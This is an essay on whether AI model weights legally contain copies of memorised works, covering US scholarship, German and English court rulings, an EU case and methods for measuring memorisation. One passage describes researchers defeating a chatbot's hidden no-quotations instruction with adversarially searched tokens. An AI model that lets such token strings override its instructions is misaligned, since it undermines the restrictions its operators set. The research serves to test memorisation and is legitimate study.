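Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights encode information about the training data but deny that extracting a text proves that the model holds a copy of it. They point out that a PDF reader can display any PDF without prior information about its contents, whereas people who extract books from models often rely on a good deal of prior knowledge. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by entering other passages from the book.

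They give two useful examples. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as an ordinary one, but it is arguably not a copy of anything if nobody has the key. A specialist may be able to recover a deleted file from a hard drive with enough effort and prior knowledge, and an extraction experiment would not distinguish that drive from one that still has the file. Both examples show that containing the information is not enough to make something a copy. They are less helpful to the developer of a model that recites a novel from its opening words, because those words act as the key and are easy to find.

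Haviv and colleagues also rely on their comparison with brain scans, since nobody concludes from a scan that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that a model under test writes the text itself. Another weakness of the comparison is that the law has separate reasons not to treat part of a person as a copy, as with the reader who has perfect recall.

Their last argument concerns who does the copying. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when a cable company let customers record programmes on its central computers, the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. Haviv and colleagues think that a user who prompts a model plays a similar part. But the parties in the cable case disagreed about who had made the recordings, not about whether the recordings existed. The argument might therefore shift responsibility for an output from the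 developer to the user, but it cannot show that the weights do not contain chapter four, and the developer trained the model. Lemley and Cooper mention a version that fits weights better, in which a court might find that nobody chose to make that copy because nobody decided to make the model memorise anything.

Haviv and colleagues concede that some models contain copies, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which keeps its training data and compares new cases with it. They want researchers to develop a formal test that works like a PDF reader, with no prior knowledge of the text. That would still be a reconstruction test, though a stricter one, so their position is closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's than the two papers' titles suggest.

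The law professor Oren Bracha has a more basic objection. According to Haviv and colleagues, he thinks that focusing on the physical act of copying misses what copyright protects, which is expression. On this view, a copy that never communicates the author's expression to anyone falls outside copyright's concern, regardless of what an expert could extract from it. Lemley and Cooper like this as policy but doubt that it is current American law. They point out that copyright protects unpublished letters, and that the same definition of a copy governs both protection and infringement. Letters are a weak example because they communicate the author's expression to their recipients. Lemley and Cooper also cite a better example, a 2007 case in which the court counted copies of software that nobody had used when it considered damages.

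Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use supports much the same conclusion as Bracha's argument. In his forthcoming article *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, Sag objects to describing models as compressed copies of their training data, because "compression" makes people think of MP3 files. Lemley and Cooper reply that this objection concerns the everyday meaning of the word and doesn't apply to the passages a model has memorised.

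### Lemley and Cooper's functional rule

Lemley and Cooper tentatively predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They disclose that Lemley has represented AI companies, which would benefit from a narrow definition of a copy. But the rule does not especially favor Meta, whose Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few characters. They think that model probably contains a copy of the book, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for making one.

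Cooper also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Grimmelmann, and that paper treats every memorised work as copied in the model. The 2026 article takes the narrower position that a model may have memorised a text in the technical sense without containing a copy of it in the legal sense, if the text is too hard to extract.

Lemley and Cooper develop the rule by comparing models with other technologies. A compressed music file is an easy case. Compression discards some of the sound, so nobody can recover the original recording exactly, but the file plays the same slightly imperfect version every time, and the listener only has to supply the file's name. The file is a copy of at least part of the recording.

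By contrast, nobody would say that Microsoft Word contains the *Harry Potter* novels. It can produce the text of any of them, but only if a user types it in. The letters and spelling checker that Word does contain help with every text equally.

The digits of pi may contain *Hamlet* and every other text, but a reader would need to know where to look. A passage of 200 characters, encoded with two digits per character, becomes a string of 400 digits. If pi's digits behave like random ones, that string will typically first appear somewhere around position 10⁴⁰⁰. Writing down that position takes about 400 digits, as many as the encoded passage itself.

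These cases differ in how much of a work the user must supply to get it back. A user can get a song from a music file with only its name, but has to supply the equivalent of the whole text to get it from Word or pi. For the same reason, Cowen's toothpick does not contain the *New York Times*. How much the user must supply is a better question for courts than whether a model "stores" or "generates" a text, because a model does a bit of both.

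The video game *No Man's Sky* is a more difficult example. It has too many planets for its makers to draw, so the software generates each one when a player arrives. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet fixed in the game. The game calculates its planets from constant starting numbers, so every player finds the same planet at a given location, although Lemley and Cooper describe the process as partly random. The player supplies only a short address and gets an entire landscape, so on the principle about what the user supplies, the planet looks rather like a stored file.

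This suggests that, at least for infringement, the principle also requires the information to have come from the original work. An unvisited planet isn't a copy of anyone's landscape, because no one drew it first. But if the studio had adjusted its software until one location reproduced a rival's painting, it would be hard to deny that the game contained the painting. Training adjusts a model in roughly this way, changing the weights to make the words of chapter four more likely.

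*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) supports treating instructions as more than a neutral tool. A company sold new levels for someone else's game. Its files contained no pictures, only instructions for which of the game's pictures to show and where. An appeals court held that the files infringed. The comparison is imperfect because the game's pictures were already on the player's computer, whereas a model can reproduce a textbook chapter only from its weights.

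Developers might prefer a 2011 case in which another appeals court held that copyright did not protect a garden, because living plants change too much to count as fixed. Lemley and Cooper think that decision went too far. Either way, the case fits a model poorly, since the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next and only the outputs vary.

### Text that appears once in a thousand tries

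Some passages fall between *Harry Potter* and books that nobody can extract, because a model produces them only occasionally. Suppose the company's model gives the true text of a paragraph from chapter four once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper argue that the model does not contain the other 999 answers in finished form, because a file small enough for one computer would then hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They think it would be odd to say that the model composes the 999 harmless answers when prompted but stores the one infringing answer. They compare what the model holds to a set of ingredients, and write that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product."

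They also give the best reply, which is that the 999 other answers may each have a probability of one in 100 million, so another 1,000 tries would probably produce the true paragraph again and none of the others. The model is clearly much more likely to produce that paragraph than any of the others. For comparison, when researchers tested Llama models on similar books published after the models were trained, the probability of getting the true text was never higher than about 10⁻¹⁶.

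Lemley and Cooper still conclude that there is probably no legal copy when a text takes thousands of attempts to reproduce. Their own principle supports the opposite conclusion, at least for a single passage. A typical passage of 50 tokens takes about 140 bits of information to encode, even with a good language model. Picking one result out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A user who sorts through 1,000 tries has therefore supplied about 10 of the 140 bits and the weights have supplied the other 130, which makes the weights much closer to a music file than to Word.

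The amount of the textbook in the prompt also matters. If the user has to type 50 tokens of the textbook to get each new 50, the user is supplying half the book. A model that needs this much prompting is a poor copy of the whole book, even if it contains a fair number of its paragraphs.

The result may also depend on the software that picks the tokens. Lemley and Cooper note that a passage with a probability of 0.1% can still be the most likely continuation of its prompt. Beam search, which looks for the most likely text instead of choosing at random, will often find such a passage and return it on every run. The same weights would then be a copy with one program but not with another. The Act refers to "a machine or device" without requiring it to be the one the developer intended, so the publisher could reasonably rely on beam search. Fewer passages are therefore in doubt than the phrase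 "once in a thousand" suggests.

A rule based on ease of extraction is also unstable, because extraction keeps getting easier. A model that contains no copy of the textbook by today's methods might count as containing one next year, although nobody has changed the file. Cooper and Grimmelmann would say that the copy was there all along. They mention the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in the year 79, which were too fragile to unroll and couldn't be read until researchers used scanners and machine learning. The scrolls were copies of their texts the whole time. This view fits the Act's reference to methods "later developed", although strictly those words describe methods of fixing a work, not of reading it. It also means that a developer could test its model carefully before release and still learn later that the model contained a copy.

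### What follows if weights are a copy

If the weights contain a copy of chapter four, the company made that copy when it trained the model. It has infringed copyright unless it has a licence or an exception applies, even if no customer ever sees the text. Copying a few protected paragraphs could be enough to infringe. Many models have memorised the copyright notice, but that alone would not infringe.

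Every further copy of the file is then another copy of the chapter, including backups and the copies a company puts on its servers to answer customers. Loading a model into a computer's working memory may also make a copy. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that loading a program into memory does. Two other appeals courts have since held that data passing through for a few seconds is not copied, but a model may stay in memory for days.

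The consequences are greatest for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private might have a few hundred copies, all in its own data centres. A developer that posts them online distributes the chapter to the public, which is a separate exclusive right of the copyright holder, and everyone who downloads the file makes another copy. Under American law, people can infringe copyright without knowing what they are copying, so a hobbyist who had never heard of the textbook could infringe. The issue also affects people who have never deliberately downloaded a model, since the U.S. Copyright Office notes that companies such as Apple include weights in software updates to customers' devices.

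Lemley and Cooper think open-weight developers may face higher damages as a result, and they see no policy reason for that. The difference in damages may be smaller than one would expect from the number of downloads, because a publisher that chooses statutory damages generally gets one award per work from each infringer, however many copies that infringer made. There is also a reason to treat open-weight and private models differently, since only a company that keeps its model private can filter the model's output.

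A court could also order the company to destroy the model, as the *New York Times* has requested in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing only the infringing text would be a narrower remedy, but Lemley and Cooper say this is very difficult, perhaps impossible to do completely, and can damage the model's other abilities. Developers can't easily avoid the problem in advance, either. Testing Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3 took more than a year of GPU time, and Books3 was only a small part of their training data.

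Even if the weights are a copy, the company may not be liable. A licence can cover that copy if its terms extend to models. Without such a licence, the company would probably rely on fair use. Lemley and Cooper think that many of the fair use arguments for training apply equally to a copy that stays hidden in the weights and only helps the model write other things. Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* partly supports them, because he found the training fair while assuming that the models had memorised the books. But the company sells access to the model, whereas it never sold its training dataset, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purposes more weight in a 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Fair use would also be harder to establish for an open-weight model that anyone can prompt for the chapter.

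The company might also argue that the copying is too trivial to matter. Courts usually apply this idea to small extracts, but they have also excused films that show a whole artwork briefly and out of focus in the background. Lemley and Cooper suggest that text no ordinary user could get out of a chatbot is similarly hard to notice. They admit that this would extend the doctrine, and cite a study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz that found such arguments usually fail.

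Lemley and Cooper dislike the rule they predict because it makes liability depend on the "metaphysical presence" of copies that nobody may ever see, and because the answer varies with each model and each book. They would prefer the law to consider only whether a model produces infringing output. Courts might reach that result by extending the decisions about data that passes briefly through a computer, but those decisions depend partly on how briefly the data lasts, and weights last for years.

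They also suggest that Congress delete the word "reproduced" from the definition, so that an object would be a copy only if people could perceive the work from it or communicate it. They doubt that Congress would improve the Act by reopening it. The deletion also may not do what they want. A PDF of chapter four on a memory stick would have to remain a copy, and a reader perceives it by running software on a file of numbers. Someone who prompts a model for the chapter does much the same thing.

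## What courts outside the United States have said about weights

American courts had not decided whether weights are a copy when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The closest ruling under American law comes from a Munich court, which in July 2026 applied the US Copyright Act to a company that had trained its music generator in the United States. The court rejected fair use but left open whether the model's weights were copies; the company's downloads and back-ups were copies regardless.

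One court has twice held that model weights can contain copies under German law. A judge in London rejected a claim that weights were infringing copies. The EU's highest court is considering a case that raises questions about training but includes very little evidence on them.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its evidence was a set of screenshots showing that ChatGPT reproduced all or much of a song's lyrics when asked a simple question, such as what the lyrics were.

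The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It compared song lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex to match by chance. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics even if the models stored them only as probability values. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

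The court could reach this result more easily than an American court could. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". It does not define a copy, so the judges did not have to decide what kind of object counts as one.

OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a training corpus, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model, because by then the analysis is over and the lyrics no longer serve any mining purpose. The judges distinguished a 2024 Hamburg decision about LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, which had downloaded a photographer's picture to check that it matched its caption. The Hamburg court allowed the download but was not asked about a trained model.

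Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court gave decisive weight to prompts that "looked simple" and accepted hand-picked screenshots as proof of what the models contained. Hand-picked examples are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT prints lyrics, but much better evidence that the lyrics are in the weights, because the prompts did not supply them.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, another critic, Jakub Wyczik, objects to the legal rule. Wyczik reads the judgment as holding that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from a model's weights infringes the reproduction right, even if the model contains no physical copy. Read this way, the rule is very close to the reconstruction test. Wyczik thinks it stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the mining exception. The complaint about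 "reproduction" closely resembles Haviv and colleagues' objection to treating extraction as proof of a copy. The complaint about the mining exception is stronger, since a developer cannot know in advance which texts a model will memorise.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. The judgment was not final because OpenAI could appeal to a higher court in Munich.

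### *GEMA v. Suno*

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates finished songs from short text prompts. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", this time claiming only the music. Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings ripped from YouTube, but stored the finished model on servers in Germany, so German law applied to the weights. Conventus Law describes the judgment in detail.

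Memorisation is harder to prove for music than for text. Suno's software rounded off the sound before training, discarding fine detail, so the weights could not contain the recordings themselves. GEMA had to show that the weights contained the tunes. It gave the model the lyrics, the title and a style label, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. For each of the six songs, the court found that an output recognisably reproduced the original music.

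Suno argued that the prompts were responsible for the output. The court answered that lyrics determine which syllables fall on a stressed beat but not the shape of the melody, since a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. It also did not think that repeating a prompt steers the model, because the input and the weights stay the same each time.

Arithmetic supports the court on the second point. A person who picks the best of 176 outputs supplies less than eight bits of information, since 2⁸ is 256, while a melody of 40 notes would take 40 bits to specify even if only two notes were plausible at each step. However, the court looked for a recognisable resemblance, which a conventional pop tune can reach more easily than an exact match. It accepted one matching output per song as enough and refused to appoint an expert.

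Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that they held six songs, not all of the data. The same reasoning would apply to a claim that a model's weights held a single textbook.

The court also loosened its definition of memorisation. In the OpenAI case, it had described the models as taking over the lyrics "completely". In *Suno*, it required only that the weights had taken over part of a work's content, beyond the patterns a model normally learns. It treated what the model took as more important than how much. A German textbook publisher might now argue that a model has memorised chapter four if it reproduces the chapter's distinctive examples with some changes to the wording.

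Suno argued that a reproduction must be stored in a stable state that someone can locate and read out reliably. The court thought that anyone with full access to the weights could do this, and that the law does not require reliable playback in any case. It compared the model to a progressive JPEG, which spreads an image's information through the file, and to an MP3, which keeps only what listeners can hear.

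#### The exception and unavoidable memorisation

As in the OpenAI case, the court held that the mining exception covers a training corpus in principle but not works that remain in the weights. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

If other courts adopted that view, commercial developers in Germany would need licences for nearly everything they train on. The view is hard to reconcile with the court's own reasoning, because the court examined six particular songs on the basis that models memorise some works and not others. Under that view, the exception would not cover a textbook that left no recoverable trace in the model if a pop song in the same training data had left one.

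MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes ways to reduce memorisation. In one, the developer leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the prediction task, so the model never has to predict every word of a passage and is less likely to be able to reproduce all of it. These methods cannot guarantee that the model has memorised nothing, and the court put that risk on the developer.

Suno would have lost the exception anyway because it lacked lawful access to the recordings. YouTube lets people listen to songs but uses a technical barrier to stop them from downloading the files, and Suno had circumvented that barrier.

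The judges also held that offering the model to the public infringed copyright because it made the songs available for retrieval, whether or not any customer retrieved them. This finding depended on both the model's memorisation of the songs and the fact that open-ended prompts produced them. Conventus Law points out that a model that produces protected works only when a user steers it towards them would need a separate analysis. That difference would probably not excuse the reproduction in the weights, which the court treated as a separate infringement. Suno can appeal the ruling.

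### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

A week before GEMA's first victory, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, the image generator also at issue in *Andersen*. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, said the developer, Stability AI, had used millions of them without permission.

Getty gave up its main copyright claims during the trial. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the outputs Getty complained about. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or trade in infringing copies, even if someone else made them. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. To be liable, the importer must also know, or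 have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so people in the UK could download it. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training the model in the UK would have involved copying its photographs. Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs, but its argument did not depend on what they contained.

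That is easy to believe given the sizes involved. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from roughly two billion images, and their weights took up about four gigabytes, an average of two bytes per image. A model with that average could still store a few images. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from one early version, concentrating on pictures that appeared many times in its training data. But Getty did not try to prove that the model had stored any of its photographs.

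Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights may qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the work or have contained it at some point. An English court had decided in 2004 that a memory chip in a games console was an infringing copy while it briefly held data from a game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph, even briefly. The model was not an infringing copy because it did not "store or reproduce" Getty's works, in the words of the judgment quoted in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*.

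In the textbook analogy, a student's notes in her own words are not a pirated book, even if she learned from a pirated photocopy.

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce pictures with a Getty or iStock watermark. The weights had therefore retained something specific from the training images. Research on repetition would predict this, since the same mark appears on a huge number of Getty's photographs. But a model that can draw a watermark cannot necessarily reproduce any of the photographs underneath.

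In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### How far the rulings conflict

A judge could agree with all three rulings, because GEMA and Getty made different claims. GEMA claimed that the models contained its members' works and submitted outputs as evidence, so the German court decided that weights which hold a work are a reproduction of it. Getty claimed that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, and the English court decided that weights which don't hold a work are not an infringing copy.

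Getty's argument was closer to the derivative-work claims that American judges rejected in *Kadrey* and *Andersen*. Such arguments have done badly on both sides of the Atlantic. A claimant who can show that a particular work is in the weights has a much better chance, though so far this has succeeded only in Munich.

The statutes also differ less than the results suggest. The UK implemented the 2001 directive before it left the EU, and its Copyright Act defines copying as including storing a work in any medium by electronic means. An English judge who saw a chatbot recite a song when given its title could easily find support in the Act for the Munich result.

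The judges differed in how they thought about weights. Smith treated them as the product of patterns and features the model learned in training. The Munich court would say the same of most of what a model learns, but it thinks a sufficiently detailed set of patterns can be the work itself. Smith did not have to decide whether such patterns count as storage, because Getty had conceded the point. She also did not have to decide what happens when a model outputs a text once in a thousand tries.

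The type of work also mattered. Anyone can check whether a chatbot's answer matches a lyric, but two photographs of the same football match may look alike because both photographers were there. Proving that a model has memorised an image therefore usually requires a closer comparison, unless the output copies accidental details such as the position of every face in a crowd.

English law could make the contents of weights especially important for models trained abroad. Suppose the chemistry company trains its model in Texas and people in London download the weights. The publisher cannot sue in England over the copying in Texas as a breach of UK copyright, but it can try to show that the downloaded weights contain chapter four. If it then sends the company its extraction results, the company will find it hard to deny that it had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy. A developer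 that keeps its weights on servers abroad would be harder to sue on this basis, because it has not imported anything.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the German dispute for every member state. The Munich court did not ask it for guidance in *Suno*, but a different case has reached the Court of Justice.

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary of the article, it described a special pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, along with the objections of critics. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court adviser says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of this was in the article. The company's main example is therefore poor evidence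 of memorisation. The company relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproduction and whether the text and data mining exception covers it. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, calls the second question "the billion-euro question" but says its connection to the facts "seems spurious at best". Verfassungsblog (2025) expected that the Court could leave aside whether a model is itself a copy.

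*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling*, by a group of independent academics, urges the judges to be cautious and calls the case "factually murky". The society also worries that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the money. The concern is plausible for models that memorise, since treating weights as copies would be hardest on open-weight developers.

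At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of "textual memorization", according to Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News. Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence the model had reproduced the articles in this case. He added that the model "constructs text probabilistically" and does not retrieve stored passages. This description is accurate but does not answer the judge's question, because a model that gives each word of a song a probability of 99% also constructs text probabilistically.

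Advocate General Szpunar's own questions also drew criticism from Guadamuz (2026), who called one line of questioning "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. The dichotomy is the usual practice of judging the copying in training separately from the chatbot's answers. Szpunar analyses the two separately in the written opinion, which followed on 3 November.

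#### Szpunar's conditions for training

Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works.

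Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reads lawful access, one of the exception's two conditions, as ruling out obvious pirate sites and getting around technical barriers. Anthropic's downloads from Library Genesis would fail this condition, as would Suno's recordings from YouTube.

Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone, as a machine-readable opt-out. He thinks even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current web crawlers can reliably understand it. This helps publishers such as OpenStax, which states its objection to AI training in ordinary prose. As crawlers start using language models that can read such notices, developers will find it harder to claim they missed one.

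His general approval of training is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *Suno* that training falls entirely outside the exception because memorisation is unavoidable. It is easier to reconcile with the narrower holding that particular songs remained in the weights, because an exception could cover training without covering everything the weights retain.

Szpunar's remarks on training, including those on the trained model itself, have limited authority. He warns that on some of these matters he offers "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases. In Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026), the law professor Eleonora Rosati, whose work Szpunar cites, says he does not want readers to draw overly broad conclusions from the opinion. Even his firmer advice does not bind the judges, although they often follow an advocate general.

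The firmer advice concerns Gemini's use of articles it looks up. Szpunar thinks a chatbot may repeat the facts in a news story but infringes the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably does not meet that test. He would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it failed to take suitable precautions.

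The judges began deliberating after the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists no judgment since. If they follow Szpunar's advice, they will not address training, and the Munich rulings will have to be tested on appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice already has the LAION case before it, though that case concerns a dataset, not a model. If one of GEMA's cases reaches the federal court, its judges would normally have to refer any unresolved question of EU law to the EU Court of Justice, and this time the referral would come with evidence that the model had output the works.

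## Setting a threshold for the reconstruction test

Suppose the publisher of the chemistry textbook and the company agree to settle their dispute with the reconstruction test. If someone can rebuild the textbook from the model's weights, the company will pay for another licence. Otherwise it owes nothing. They hire an expert to run the test, and the expert asks what counts as rebuilding a textbook.

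### What the expert has to decide

Very different results can score the same on the obvious measure, the percentage of the book that comes out. Five hundred scattered passages of 37 words each make up 7.7% of a 240,000-word textbook, and so does one continuous chapter of 18,500 words, but a student could study only the chapter.

The percentage also depends on the shortest match that counts. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper. Liu and colleagues counted matches as short as five words in their experiments with further training. In 24 of their 243 tests, each of one model on one book, they reported recovering 20–51% of the book, although no answer contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

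The expert also needs to know how close a match must be. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in each 50-token passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly reproduce within 100,000 tries rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. Under copyright law, the tolerance should probably depend on the book. Haviv and colleagues explain that mostly factual works get "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying, while novels get "thick" protection, which can also cover characters and plot. A near-verbatim rule therefore suits a chemistry textbook fairly well but is too lenient for a novel.

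The threshold also depends on how much of the book the expert may type in, and how often. The number of tries has no natural limit. Cooper and colleagues use 100,000 as an example of a realistic number, which is reasonable for a program but not for a student. If courts adopt the functional rule that Lemley and Cooper predict, under which a model contains a copy only if extraction is fairly easy, they will presumably favour short prompts and few tries.

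The company wants the expert to test the model through the chatbot, as an ordinary customer would. The publisher wants the expert to have the weights, which would allow the expert to calculate probabilities, choose the decoding method and train the model further. The company's position is reasonable if it keeps the weights private, but much weaker if the model is open-weight, because every user can then do what the expert can.

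Finally, the parties have to decide whether the test should take the company's filters into account. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, showed how a filter can mislead a tester. They gave the chatbot version of Llama 2 7B a hidden instruction not to supply famous quotations, and it refused to supply any. But when they added a few odd tokens, found by computer search, to the request, the chatbot produced a well-known line about imperfection and beauty. They call this an "illusion of compliance".

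The reconstruction test concerns the weights, so filters shouldn't affect the result. But a publisher that only wants to stop customers from reading chapter four for free may care more about the filtered product than about the weights.

### A prompt shorter than the passage

Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a single number that settles several of these questions, the adversarial compression ratio:

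ratio = tokens in the passage ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

A passage counts as memorised if its length in tokens, divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, is above a threshold. The paper's experiments use a threshold of 1. If the shortest prompt that produces a textbook's 40-token definition of enthalpy has 10 tokens, the ratio is 4 and the model has memorised the definition. If that prompt has 50 tokens, the ratio is only 0.8, so the definition doesn't count as memorised. The test uses greedy decoding, so each prompt needs to be tried only once.

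To find the shortest prompt, software starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the passage more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish, but the test is harder to evade than asking a model to complete a passage from its opening words, because a developer can train the model not to complete it.

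In the paper's version of the textbook analogy, a comedian who tells someone else's jokes is stealing, but a newcomer who learns from recordings of great comedians is doing nothing wrong. The ratio is meant to distinguish the two cases by showing whether the model can produce a passage from an input shorter than the passage.

Its main fault is that a short prompt can also produce text the model never trained on. Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model very likely had trained on, had a ratio of only 1.21. They had relaxed the original test's rule slightly, requiring a high probability for each token instead of an exact output.

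The Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark, including "worst" and "scenario". But even a prompt that shares no words with the remark can supply a lot of information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token can carry up to 15 bits. A good language model can encode ordinary English in about 2.8 bits per token. The 22-token prompt could therefore, in principle, carry 330 bits, about five times as many as it takes to encode the remark.

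By this arithmetic, a ratio of 1 is too low to rule out the prompt as the source of the text, and a safe threshold would be above 5. That may be too strict, since the search is unlikely to use the prompt's full capacity. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not fix a threshold, but suggest alternatives such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. They also exclude requests such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long output from a short prompt without any memorised text.

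### Comparing the book with text outside the training data

Cooper and colleagues think any test of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. To illustrate this, they ran a deliberately bad test in which they asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training, so the first figure alone is not evidence of memorisation.

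To apply their method to the chemistry textbook, the expert would:

1. take passages from the textbook, and passages of the same length from similar textbooks published after the model's training;
2. measure how likely the model is to produce each passage, using the same kind of prompt for both groups;
3. choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as one in 1,000, and set the threshold so that new passages exceed it no more often than that;
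4. count a passage from the textbook as memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

With 5,000 comparison passages and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among them. In the tests of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, this threshold was a probability of 0.95 for ten-token passages and about 0.000009 for 50-token ones. A 50-token passage can therefore meet the threshold even if the model would produce it only about once in 110,000 tries.

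The false-alarm rate applies to each passage separately, so an expert who tests 5,000 passages from a book the model never trained on should expect about five false alarms. The rate holds only if the expert draws the passages at random from a large collection. When Cooper and colleagues tested single books, they used the highest score in a newer book as the threshold and claimed no particular error rate. An expert testing one textbook could not claim one either.

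Finding a good comparison can be difficult. Cooper and colleagues used a newer *Hunger Games* novel, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly memorised, so they had to remove the quotations. A new edition of the chemistry textbook would be nearly useless, because most of its text would come from the old one. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a test of his Sherlock Holmes stories would need a looser comparison, such as recent mysteries by other authors.

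### Two kinds of error

The comparison limits how often the expert wrongly reports memorisation, but not how often the expert misses it, so a failed extraction does not prove that chapter four is absent. Cooper and colleagues write that researchers generally treat a false claim of memorisation as a worse error than missing a real case. This convention makes sense in a scientific paper, but in a dispute it favours the company. The parties could balance the two errors differently, for example by accepting one false alarm in 100.

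Treating every extracted passage as the publisher's is the opposite error. A comparison with new books can show that the model memorised a passage, but not that the passage is protected expression or that it came from this textbook. The model may have memorised a safety warning that appears in every chemistry book, or a quotation from a scientist who died in 1850.

*Mimir* (2026), a paper about a small language model trained on data its developers considered permissible to use, shows how large this error can be. An audit gave the model 64 tokens from a source and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 64. In more than 136 million tests, it did so 5,562 times. An AI model and then a human reviewer sorted the matches and found that only 61 contained coherent prose and one contained expressive prose. The most serious case was the predictable continuation of a traditional, repetitive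 song.

Counting every match would therefore have overstated the number of risky outputs by a factor of about 90. The proportion would probably be very different for a model trained on novels, but the check is worth making for any model. American courts do the same in copyright cases, setting aside unprotected material before comparing what remains.

### A textbook whose definitions come out word for word

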